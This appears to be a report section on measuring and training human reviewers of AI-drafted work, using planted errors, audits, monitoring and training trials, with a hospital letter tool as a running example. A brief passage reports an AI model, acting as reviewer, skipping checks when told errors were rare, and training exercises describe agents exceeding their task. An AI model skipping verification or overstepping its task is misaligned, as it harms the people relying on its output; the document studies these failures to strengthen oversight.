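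Reviewers can also spot errors by their style. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model wrote contradictions into research papers. Human raters examined 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences. A reviewer might notice only the awkward fit and still get credit for finding the contradiction. Before the test, a colleague who doesn't know which drafts contain errors can try to identify those drafts from the wording alone.

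To calculate the false-alarm rate, the test also needs drafts that someone has confirmed to be correct. They should look as artificial as the faulty ones. If only faulty drafts have made-up patients, reviewers will learn to distrust unfamiliar names.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) shows how to test reviewers during real work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old breast scans, half of them with confirmed cancers, into a hospital's normal screening. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a planted scan. The scans had fictitious names and record numbers, and the researchers kept the results out of official records. Radiologists learned that a case was a test when they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

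A consultant who has just met her patients would recognise a fictitious one, so the hospital would have to plant each error in a copy of a real draft letter. The software would have to withhold that copy whatever she decides, then show her the original for a proper review. Planting one error per 100 letters would keep errors rare and, at 30,000 letters a year, give the hospital 50 results in two months.

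### Telling reviewers what they missed

Airport security already combines planted errors with feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who spot a fake weapon learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below the standard have to retrain.

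Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the ordinary Ts when the researchers added displays with a known T and feedback, and false alarms stayed rare. In a further experiment with two targets, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. If the hospital plants only wrong doses, consultants may get better at finding them but remain just as likely to overlook a missing test.

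Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection but also false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Planted errors are therefore better justified as a way to measure review than to improve it.

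### What the EduPanel experts caught

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a planted-error test with 12 people who had teaching experience. The participants scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each aspect, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores by at least two points.

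The analysis compared 26 planted errors with 80 correct AI scores, and counted an error as caught if an expert rated their agreement with the score at 1 or 2 out of 5. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d-prime of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, the largest error possible on the five-point scale.

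Experts revised their own scores only slightly more often after a wrong AI score (21%) than after a correct one (17%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a problem without changing their rating. Keeping the rating was often right in this experiment, because the experts had already given their own scores and a wrong AI score was no reason to change them. But in an office, an AI's draft usually goes out unless someone changes it, so a workplace test has to record what happened to each draft as well as whether the reviewer had doubts.

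The study was small, and one researcher decided which scores were correct after reading the AI's comments as well as the experts'. Its rates are still useful for showing what a reviewer with moderate discrimination would achieve. Applied to 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, they give:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Correct drafts | 95 | 855 | 950 |

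Reviewers flag 117 drafts, but fewer than one in five of these are wrong. People whose drafts come back will mostly find nothing to fix and may stop taking the flags seriously. Of the 883 drafts that pass, 3.2% are wrong, compared with 5% before review.

### How sure the result is

If reviewers catch 22 of 50 planted errors in a test, their catch rate is 44%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 58%. The organisation can't tell whether its reviewers catch a third of the errors or more than half. It would need roughly 380 planted errors to estimate the catch rate to within 5 percentage points. Adding correct drafts to the test would make only the false-alarm rate more precise.

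Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. If a reviewer catches 4 of 10 errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%, so a ranking of reviewers would mostly reflect luck. Results also remain uncertain when many judgements are about the same few errors. The EduPanel experts made 312 judgements about only 26 different planted errors, and another 26 might have been easier or harder to catch.

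### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the original 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people looked for a target in a series of images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%.

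Evans and colleagues found a similar difference among the radiologists. During normal screening, when about 1% of scans showed cancer, they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a single laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed during normal work. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

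People seem to miss rare targets mainly because their threshold for reporting one changes. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people much less willing to report a target, with no reliable change in d-prime, a measure of how well they distinguish targets from other items. Professionals were affected about as much as beginners. Feedback after every item was associated with a larger shift, presumably because people were repeatedly told that there was nothing to find. The average shift may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

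These experiments used images, which is a different task from checking a letter against a patient's notes, but a reviewer who has approved 200 sound letters has the same reason to expect the next one to be sound. In the EduPanel test, the researchers had altered 34 of the 120 scores (28%), far above the 5% error rate in the example of 1,000 drafts. If rarer errors raised the reviewers' threshold for flagging a draft by 0.3 and left their d-prime unchanged, the reviewers would catch about 16 of the 50 wrong drafts instead of 22, and flag about 54 correct ones instead of 95.

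### Checking the test against real errors

Besides rarity, a planted-error test can make reviewers look better than they are because organisers tend to choose errors they can defend as clear mistakes. Dong and colleagues dropped 8 of their 34 altered scores because the experts' consensus was unclear or spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. That made the test fairer, but real errors of this kind still occur, and reviewers probably miss many of them.

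Organisations can estimate how many errors reviewers catch by looking for real errors in finished work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends an independent audit after the review, by someone who doesn't know whether AI helped produce the work. Suppose reviewers flag 117 of 1,000 drafts and a specialist confirms that 22 of these were wrong. An auditor then checks 200 of the 883 approved drafts and finds six errors, which suggests about 26 errors among all 883. The estimated catch rate is 22 out of 48, or 46%.

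If the auditor overlooks a third of the errors, about 40 got through and the catch rate is nearer 35%. Six errors are also too few for a precise estimate, so the number that got through could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 56. The audit can check the planted-error test but can't replace it. If the test gives a catch rate of 90% and the audit gives 46%, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.

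### Indicators of effective review

Catch rates don't show why reviewers miss errors. Ghanem proposes indicators for the conditions that good review depends on, including these:

| Condition | Indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted errors without AI help | A skilled reviewer may still skim on a busy day |
| Time | Median review time against the time available, and the length of the queue | A draft can stay open while nobody reads it |
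| Information | Share of decision records with missing fields | People can fill in a form by copying the last one |
| Independent judgement | Share of decisions in which the reviewer recorded a view before seeing the AI's, and how often the two differed | A hurried first view adds little |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted errors over time | Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors |
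| Power to stop | Time taken to halt the system in a drill | Staff may know that the drill is coming |

The third column does not come from Ghanem, whose proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment testing whether organisations with better indicators catch more errors. The indicators are most useful in combination. If the catch rate falls while the queue grows, reviewers probably need fewer drafts. If they have plenty of time and still miss the same type of error, they may lack the knowledge or source to spot it.

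### When review can stop

If a system makes very few errors, the organisation may want to stop reviewing its outputs. Lijo gives a rule for how much evidence it needs first. The organisation sets the highest error rate, q, at which skipping review would be acceptable, then audits drafts until about 3/q in a row have no errors. It can then be 95% confident that the true error rate is below q. The rule rearranges the 3/n limit from release testing to give the number of drafts needed for a chosen error rate. An acceptable rate of 4.5% requires 67 consecutive error-free drafts, and a rate of 0.85% requires 352.

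These numbers hold only if the auditor finds every error. An auditor who finds only half of them needs about twice as many clean audits. The result also applies only to the kind of task and the system version that the auditor checked.

Lijo's paper includes an experiment on what happens when a reviewer trusts a system too much, with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. The model could check the figures in short financial briefs against company filings. When 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure but Lijo told the model that only 3% did, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, no brief went out with a wrong figure. People might react differently, so the experiment can't show how much they would check.

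### Monitoring after release

The share of errors that reviewers catch may change within months, so someone has to keep checking a sample of the work they approve. Part of the sample should be random, to estimate the overall error rate, and part should come from the riskiest cases, such as letters that change a patient's medication.

Small monthly samples reliably detect only large changes in the error rate. Suppose 3% of approved letters normally contain an error, and the hospital investigates whenever a random sample of 100 includes eight or more letters with errors. This will cause a false alarm in about 1% of months. If the error rate doubles to 6%, the hospital has only a one-in-four chance of noticing in any given month. If it rises to 12%, the chance is over 90%. The safety officer should therefore also add up the results over several months.

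Automated tests can miss problems that a person would see. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a live AI system with 4,286 automated tests and 827 governance checks, which all kept passing during most of the incidents in the study. The best way to find silent failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would. The paper concentrates on failures that the tests missed, so it can't show how many failures the tests prevented. The system's developers also had a language model criticise the previous day's outputs. It found real faults, including a fabrication, but also reported missing text when nothing was missing. At the hospital, the safety officer could open some letters exactly as patients receive them, to check that the box with follow-up tests hasn't disappeared in printing.

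Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever the model, its supplier or its fine-tuning changes. A new model may make errors unlike those in the planted set. The hospital can keep some old planted errors for comparison and add errors from the new model's drafts. It should keep the set secret and replace items regularly, because reviewers who know the answers will score well without finding anything.

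Monitoring adds measured error and catch rates to the withdrawal conditions that the medical director set before release:

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| A signed letter contains a wrong dose | Suspends the tool and checks earlier letters for the same fault |
| Eight or more errors in a monthly sample of 100 | Suspends the tool in the affected clinics until someone finds the cause |
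| The supplier changes the model without notice | Returns to dictation until the tool passes its tests again |
| The catch rate on planted errors is clearly below the agreed minimum | Cuts the number of drafts per reviewer and examines the review screen |

"Clearly" in the last row also needs a numerical definition. If the agreed minimum is 60%, reviewers whose true rate is above it could easily catch only 27 out of 50 errors (54%). A result of 20 out of 50 is clearly below the minimum, because even the top of its confidence interval is under 60%.

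## What staff need to know and how to teach it

When reviewers miss planted errors, an employer's first idea is often to send them on a course. Whether that helps depends on why they missed them. A consultant may never have looked at the relevant line in the notes, or she may have looked and not realised that the letter was wrong. She may even have noticed the mistake and signed anyway, because she didn't know she could send the letter back. Her catch rate is therefore roughly a product:

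catch rate = chance she looks in the right place × chance she then recognises the error × chance she then acts on it

In an example with invented figures, an employee looks in the right place for 50% of errors, recognises 90% of those and acts on 95% of the ones she recognises, so she catches 43% of all errors. If a course on the tool's typical failures raises the first figure to 70%, she catches 60%. A temporary clerk also looks in the right place for 50% of errors, but recognises only 30% of those and acts on half of the ones he recognises. The same course would raise the share of errors he catches from 7.5% to 10.5%.

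Reviewers who know how the tool fails know where to look for errors. A consultant who knows that it drops follow-up tests from long notes can check for those first. She also needs to know the subject well enough to recognise an error. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study, for example, had the reporting rules on their screens but often couldn't apply them. She has to know what she may reject and whom to tell before she can act on an error, and her manager has to support her when letters go out late.

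A general AI course teaches staff only part of what they need to know about how their tool fails. They learn that a language model produces plausible text and can invent facts, but not that this particular tool copies doses from old prescriptions. The course adds no medical knowledge. A lecturer can encourage staff to challenge the tool's output, but only their employer can give them the authority and time to do so.

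### What each role must be able to do

Staff who never check letters also affect whether errors get through, so an organisation needs to train more than just its reviewers.

| Role | What the person must be able to do | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Apply the guidelines to hard cases, and mark down a smooth answer that leaves something out | Pairs of answers in which the smoother one is wrong |
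| Tester | Turn a worry into test cases, and work out how much a clean result proves | A copy of the tool with known faults |
| Reviewer | List what a text must contain, trace its claims and reject it if necessary | Drafts with planted errors, mixed with sound ones |
| Agent supervisor | Read the log, refuse actions outside the task, stop the agent and finish the work by hand | A simulated run in which the agent exceeds its task |
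| Manager who sets the workload | Work out how many outputs staff can check, and cut the number when the queue grows | A weekly plan with more drafts than hours to check them |
| Executive who approves a release | Find what a test report leaves out, and refuse or limit the release | A report on tests that skipped an important group of patients |

Britain's Government Communications, which built a generative AI tool called Assist for government press and publicity staff, trains managers separately. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), which it published, illustrates why with an invented manager, Robert, who cuts his team because he assumes that AI assistants will do the work. The remaining staff can't keep up and are afraid to object. Training these staff to check AI output more carefully would not solve this. The UK Government playbook also expects decision makers and senior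 owners of AI projects to learn about the risks.

Agent supervisors are the hardest group to test with existing material. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, found no validated test that combines permission decisions, changes in a task's scope and recovery from errors with the other skills the role needs, though tests of the separate skills may exist. The hospital could build its own exercise, in which an agent that should be booking kidney tests starts cancelling appointments. The supervisor would have to notice the problem, stop the agent and rebook the affected patients.

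### Why self-ratings can't replace a test

How staff rate their own AI skills is a poor guide to how they perform, though asking them would cost less than testing them. *Beyond AI Literacy* combined three comparisons of self-rated and tested knowledge and found a correlation of 0.055, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect match. At that level, self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. The estimate is rough because all three comparisons came from one research programme, but adding a result from another study raised it only to 0.079. Neither figure was clearly different from zero.

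Self-ratings may also fail to predict what people do. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own skills predicted neither how they managed their use of a language model nor how well they did on a science task. This may be partly because one of the questionnaires measured awareness of one's own thinking in general. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) found that students who rated themselves higher tended to score lower, but the reported statistics imply a sample of only about a dozen students, so this could easily be chance.

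People can sometimes judge their factual knowledge well. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), participants' ratings of their own machine learning knowledge correlated strongly with their test scores (0.71). However, skill in prompting the AI and filtering its answers made more difference to the outcome, and the researchers did not ask participants to rate that skill.

People do not always overestimate themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 people to predict their scores on a six-question test. In all five groups, including those that had practised with AI, people did slightly better on average than they had predicted. They also tended to be more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. A reviewer's doubt about a particular letter may therefore be worth recording, even if her opinion of her overall skill is not very useful.

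People also underestimate how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For easy tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. An employer who uses a survey to decide who needs training will probably overlook some heavy users.

Optional training has a similar weakness. Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025) reports that many of those who signed up for Assist already had experience of AI and felt confident with it. If confidence is a poor guide to skill, the hospital should not exempt confident consultants from training or assume that volunteers are the ones who need it.

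### A training programme

The hospital's programme starts with a test, before any teaching. Each consultant checks faulty and sound drafts against the notes. The trainer then highlights the errors the consultant missed, along with some correct passages, and asks her about each. If she spots a mistake once it is highlighted, she needs to learn where to look. If she still sees nothing wrong, she may lack subject knowledge or the right source. If she noticed it earlier but approved the letter anyway, the hospital should find out why before it books a course.

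Teaching then concentrates on the tool's own failures, starting with why they happen. Rose Luckin, who heads EDUCATE Ventures Research, describes in ITPro's *What are the minimum skills for AI use?* a training session that spent 45 minutes on writing prompts and never explained what a language model does or why it hallucinates. She would explain that first, then build checking habits and have staff practise on real tasks with genuine failures. The hospital already has examples from its release tests and monthly samples. For each common failure, the trainer can show an example, the kind of notes that tend to cause it and how often it occurs.

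One of Luckin's habits is the "wobble test", in which the user asks the tool for sources and challenges its claims to see whether the answer holds up. This sometimes helped participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. But the tool may also defend a false claim fluently, or abandon a true one because the user seems to doubt it. A consultant who has the patient's notes should check the answer against them instead.

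Practice should include planted errors because people learn little from mistakes they never discover. Slater (2026) observes in *AI skills at work* that staff in many organisations learn to use AI informally, through trial and error. But a consultant who overlooks a missing kidney test gets no signal of her mistake, and may conclude that a quick glance was enough. In training, she can learn immediately what she missed and where the evidence was. She should also learn which sound drafts she rejected.

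Becker and colleagues' search experiments suggest that the planted errors should match the range of real ones. The trainer can begin with many faulty drafts, so that staff have plenty to learn from, and then make errors rarer, as they are at work.

Consultants also practise writing letters without the tool. They write a letter from the notes alone and then compare it with the tool's draft, so they have to decide what the letter should contain before they see what the tool included. This also prepares them to work when the hospital suspends the tool.

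The hospital tests the consultants again several weeks later, with different drafts. Half of them should take test A before the course and test B afterwards, and the other half should take them in the reverse order, so that an easier second test isn't mistaken for improvement. The hospital can also train half of the consultants two months later than the rest and use them as a comparison group until then. It should count false alarms as well as errors caught.

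When the supplier changes the model, the hospital uses the new round of release tests to update the course. Suppose the new model no longer drops follow-up tests but sometimes confuses the left and right kidney. Consultants who trained on the old list of failures will be looking for missing tests instead of kidney mix-ups. A 20-minute briefing may be enough to correct this, and the hospital can check by planting a few errors of the new kind and seeing whether the consultants catch them.

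### A half-day for consultants

Here is how the hospital could fit most of this into a morning for consultants who review clinic letters:

| Time | What they do |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Check eight drafts against the notes, four of them faulty, without help |
| 9:35 | Learn how the tool writes a letter, and see its five most common faults |
| 10:00 | Watch a colleague check one letter aloud, from her list of what it must contain to her decision |
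| 10:15 | Check six more drafts, with feedback after each |
| 11:00 | Break |
| 11:15 | Write two letters without the tool, then compare them with its drafts |
| 11:45 | Practise rejecting a draft, reporting a repeated fault and asking the medical director to suspend the tool |
| 12:05 | Check eight new drafts, four of them faulty, without help |
| 12:40 | Go through the results, and tell the trainer what makes checking difficult at work |
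| 13:00 | Finish |

The medical director should attend at 11:45 to tell consultants that they may reject drafts even when a clinic is running late. If she can't promise that, the hospital has a problem the course won't solve.

Four faulty drafts are too few to grade an individual consultant. Someone who normally catches half of the errors has a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four. The combined results of 20 consultants give a rough idea of which faults the group misses. The test at 12:05 measures only what they can do an hour or two after the lesson, and faulty drafts are far more common in it than usual. The hospital therefore still needs the later test and planted errors in real work.

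The morning course takes a total of 80 hours for 20 consultants. If the hospital sends 30,000 letters a year and 4% of the drafts contain an error, 1,200 drafts are faulty. Raising the catch rate by 5 percentage points for a year would stop 60 more of them, which works out to 1 hour and 20 minutes of training per error. The hospital could compare that with the work needed to link each instruction in the notes to the letter on the review screen, which would help every consultant, including those who missed the course.

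### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who no longer does the work may gradually lose the knowledge that makes her review useful. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) is the best-known evidence. It studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps on the colonoscopy video, and looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

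The study was observational and had no comparison centres, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. The software also wasn't generative. It marked areas of an image, whereas the letter tool writes text for a consultant to check, so the study can't show how large a fall to expect with letters. But something similar could plausibly happen. A consultant who dictates a letter has to decide what the family doctor needs to know. If she only reads drafts, she makes that decision less often, although she needs to make it to notice when a draft leaves something out.

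Research on wider use of AI has similar but less specific findings. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that people who routinely hand over work to AI and rarely evaluate themselves show small to moderate declines in awareness of their own thinking and in the accuracy of their judgements. Because the review looked for negative effects, it is a poor guide to how common they are.

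Government Communications suggests that organisations consider what would happen if a tool became too expensive or an attack made it unavailable. It recommends contingency plans and up-to-date records of critical skills. Written records help a newcomer, but consultants also need to keep using the skill. The hospital could have them dictate the letters for one clinic in twenty and test once a year how many errors they find without AI. If they find fewer than before, the hospital can increase the share of letters they dictate.

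Junior doctors, by contrast, may never have had the skill. If they start by approving drafts, they may see hundreds of finished letters without ever deciding what to include. They should write letters themselves and have a senior colleague correct them before they review the tool's drafts.

### How published frameworks compare

Several public bodies have published frameworks that employers can use to plan AI training. The closest to the programme above is a US one, *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework*. Its five content areas include evaluating outputs for accuracy, completeness and faulty logic. It recommends hands-on practice with real job tasks, feedback, separate training for managers and regular updates. It also states that workers remain responsible for what they produce with AI, but doesn't mention giving them the time or authority to reject an output.

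The European Union's DigComp 3.0 covers general digital skills for citizens and workers. According to the Joint Research Centre's *European Commission updates its digital competence framework* (2025), it contains more than 500 learning outcomes and includes AI in every area. This makes it useful for planning a curriculum, but an employer still has to select the outcomes that matter for a role and add training on how its own tool fails. The centre also reports that 30% of EU workers use AI systems and 15% have had AI training, so at least half of those who use AI at work have had no training in it.

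In England, Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) lists six basic skills, such as writing clear instructions and understanding risks. Checking outputs and spotting errors are part of the skill of analysing information with AI tools. Anyone who completes an approved course on all six receives a virtual badge. Skills England says the badge lets employers know that someone can use simple AI tools safely and effectively, but completing a course doesn't show how many errors a person catches.

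The benchmark will influence a lot of training. *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026) says that Skills England used it to assess a set of free online courses, and that the government wants to improve the skills of 10 million workers by 2030. The courses' developers include Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft. These companies know AI well but also profit when more people use it, so an employer should check how much of a course is about finding faults.

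The guidance on Assist deals most directly with the conditions for good review. Government Communications recommends giving reviewers relevant expertise, enough time and the authority to challenge outputs. It based its compulsory course on risks it had identified in the tool's use. For example, the course compares the technology to predictive text so that users will hesitate before giving it a calculation. The toolkit also rejects what it calls the "may contain nuts" approach, in which staff read a general warning but get no instructions for their own tasks.

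Its published results are less informative about oversight. By May 2025, 70% of government communicators had completed the training, completion had risen by 180%, and users' confidence in using AI at work had improved by 23%. None of these figures measures whether trained communicators catch more errors. Government Communications tests efficiency more rigorously. Because people often overestimate how much time a tool saves them, it also times staff with and without Assist. It could test its training similarly by giving trained and untrained communicators the same drafts with planted errors.

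## Whether training improves review: the trials

To test whether a course makes reviewers better, researchers have to compare people who took it with similar people who didn't. Both groups also need to judge a mixture of wrong and correct outputs, because a course that only makes people suspicious will lead them to flag more of both. Few trials with generative AI meet both conditions, and the two that come closest tested school students.

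Comparing people who already know about AI with people who don't is easier than running a trial, but it gives weaker evidence. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who called themselves "extremely familiar" with it (cited in Puppart and Aru, 2025, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*). But the clinicians who knew machine learning well may also have been more confident in their own judgement, and a course wouldn't necessarily give the others that confidence.

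### A four-minute text about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru avoided this problem by assigning training at random. They tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The 17 in the control group read a short general introduction to ChatGPT. The other 19 read the same introduction and then an explanation of how the program predicts text, where it goes wrong and how to write prompts, with screenshots of real errors. The trained group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, compared with 0.9 minutes in the control group.

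Everyone then worked on eight maths and logic puzzles meant for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's worked answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students decided whether to use it. If they rejected it, they chose from four other answers.

| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
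| Correct answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| d-prime | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Threshold for rejecting | 0.15 | 0.51 |

Students who read the full text accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from 27 points fewer to 13 points more. They also rejected more correct answers. That increase, 18 points, was statistically significant, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 33.

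The last two rows of the table are estimates from the group averages. A student who accepts 48.7% of wrong answers catches 51.3%, so d-prime, which measures how well people tell wrong answers from correct ones, comes out as follows:

with the full text: z(51.3%) − z(36.8%) = 0.033 − (−0.336) = 0.37

with the introduction only: z(44.1%) − z(19.1%) = −0.148 − (−0.874) = 0.73

The text seems to have made students more willing to reject ChatGPT's answers, but no better at choosing which ones to reject. With so few students and only four puzzles of each kind, the trial was too small to show that the text halved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in d-prime, which measures that ability, runs from roughly −1.0 to 0.3.

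If reviewers checked 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, and behaved like these students, those who had read the full text would catch about 26 errors instead of 22. They would also reject about 350 correct drafts instead of about 180.

The rejection rates may overstate students' doubts, because some students may have refused an answer to solve the puzzle themselves, not because they thought ChatGPT was wrong. Puppart and Aru tried to discourage this by leaving ChatGPT's answer out of the later options. They also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, and they mention no such rule for the control text. This probably removed some careless readers from the trained group, which should have made the training look better.

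A larger trial could still find a benefit. Researchers would need about 250 students in each group to reliably detect a 7-point fall in accepted wrong answers.

### Why the text may not have helped

Students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations, which they may have already known. They also spent no longer on their decisions, averaging 1.56 minutes against 1.64 in the control group.

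Puppart and Aru suspect that hasty thinking is part of the problem, because students who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them. But students who took longer over correct answers also rejected more of those, so telling people to slow down might produce the same mixed result as the text did.

One puzzle was to find the heaviest of several objects. ChatGPT's working gave one of them a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. To notice that this weight was impossible, students had to read the working, but they didn't need to know how a language model works.

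Students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. A reviewer can return a rejected letter to someone else, but a worker who has to correct it alone also needs to know the subject.

Two earlier experiments with short texts had better results, according to Puppart and Aru. In 2021, Chiang and Yin warned participants that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data, and the participants then accepted less of its wrong advice. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

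With Chiang and Yin's warning, people could be more suspicious of unfamiliar data and trust the system elsewhere. A general text about hallucination doesn't indicate which answer to doubt. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) also found that specific advice helped. They gave people specific tips on spotting AI-generated images, general media tips or no tips.

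This can't be the whole explanation, since Morrill and Noetel's text was also about AI in general. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Their trial was also small enough that it could have missed a real benefit.

### A two-hour workshop with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Olivier Clerc and colleagues tested a longer course, a two-hour workshop, on pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six pupils attended and 40 did not. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. Pupils discussed faulty answers as a class. They then worked in small groups, predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the result and improving the prompt if necessary.

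Two days later, all the pupils did six science exercises with a chatbot. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils didn't know that three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own, and then ask the chatbot further questions before writing an answer in their own words.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
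| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final mark out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for good prompts could easily be due to chance. Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at judging the chatbot's answers, in that their verdicts on whether an answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt was good or poor.

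The increase in follow-up questions is the most encouraging result. Poor prompts tended to produce vague or incomplete answers, so asking for more is a little like sending back an incomplete letter. But the test did not require pupils to find a false statement in a convincing answer. Clerc and colleagues state that neither the workshop nor the test covered checking facts against outside sources, which is most of what a consultant does when reviewing a clinic letter.

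Pupils who attended the workshop also had a higher average d-prime for telling good prompts from poor ones (0.53 against 0.28), but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −0.1 to 0.6). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had. It fits this explanation that when pupils without the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower than when they accepted one, while workshop pupils' answers scored no lower. Workshop pupils seem to have learned what to do after rejecting a suggestion, which the Estonian students often didn't know.

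The groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable and did not test pupils' knowledge of science beforehand. They also had to leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and who may have been less motivated than the rest. The comparisons of follow-up questions and verdicts cover only cases in which a pupil accepted the suggested prompt, and workshop pupils accepted fewer poor prompts.

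Pupils may also have improved partly because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see, having just spent two hours learning to question a chatbot. Puppart and Aru reduced this risk by telling students that their study was about motivation in solving puzzles.

### Twenty hours of training for doctors

Doctors resemble the hospital's consultants more closely than schoolchildren do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, who later tested a coloured warning light. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The registry entry, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, shows that doctors needed hands-on practice to take part.

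Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Doctors with unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly wrong recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

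The trial shows that errors in the advice still lowered the performance of doctors with 20 hours of training. It doesn't show that the training failed, because there was no untrained group. Without the course, wrong advice might have lowered the doctors' performance by 25 points or by the same 14.

It also does not show that the doctors followed wrong advice whenever they scored lower. A doctor who recognises all three errors and ignores those recommendations still has to solve three cases by herself, while a doctor in the other group has sound advice for all six. The first doctor will probably score lower even though she reviewed the advice perfectly.

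Another trial in Pakistan gives a rough idea of how much losing good advice could matter. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 doctors, again all trained in using language models. Those who could consult a model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If doctors lost a benefit of that size on half their cases, their average score would fall by nearly 14 points, about as much as it did in the trial with planted errors.

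The match may be a coincidence, since the doctors differed and the cases may have too. Some doctors surely followed wrong recommendations, but we can't tell how many from the overall scores, and losing good advice could explain much of the gap. A third group with no advice on the three altered cases would have let the researchers separate the two effects.

The result is also an average that includes doctors who didn't look at the advice. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Its errors can't have misled the others, so the effect on doctors who saw them was probably larger than the average.

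### Courses without an untrained group

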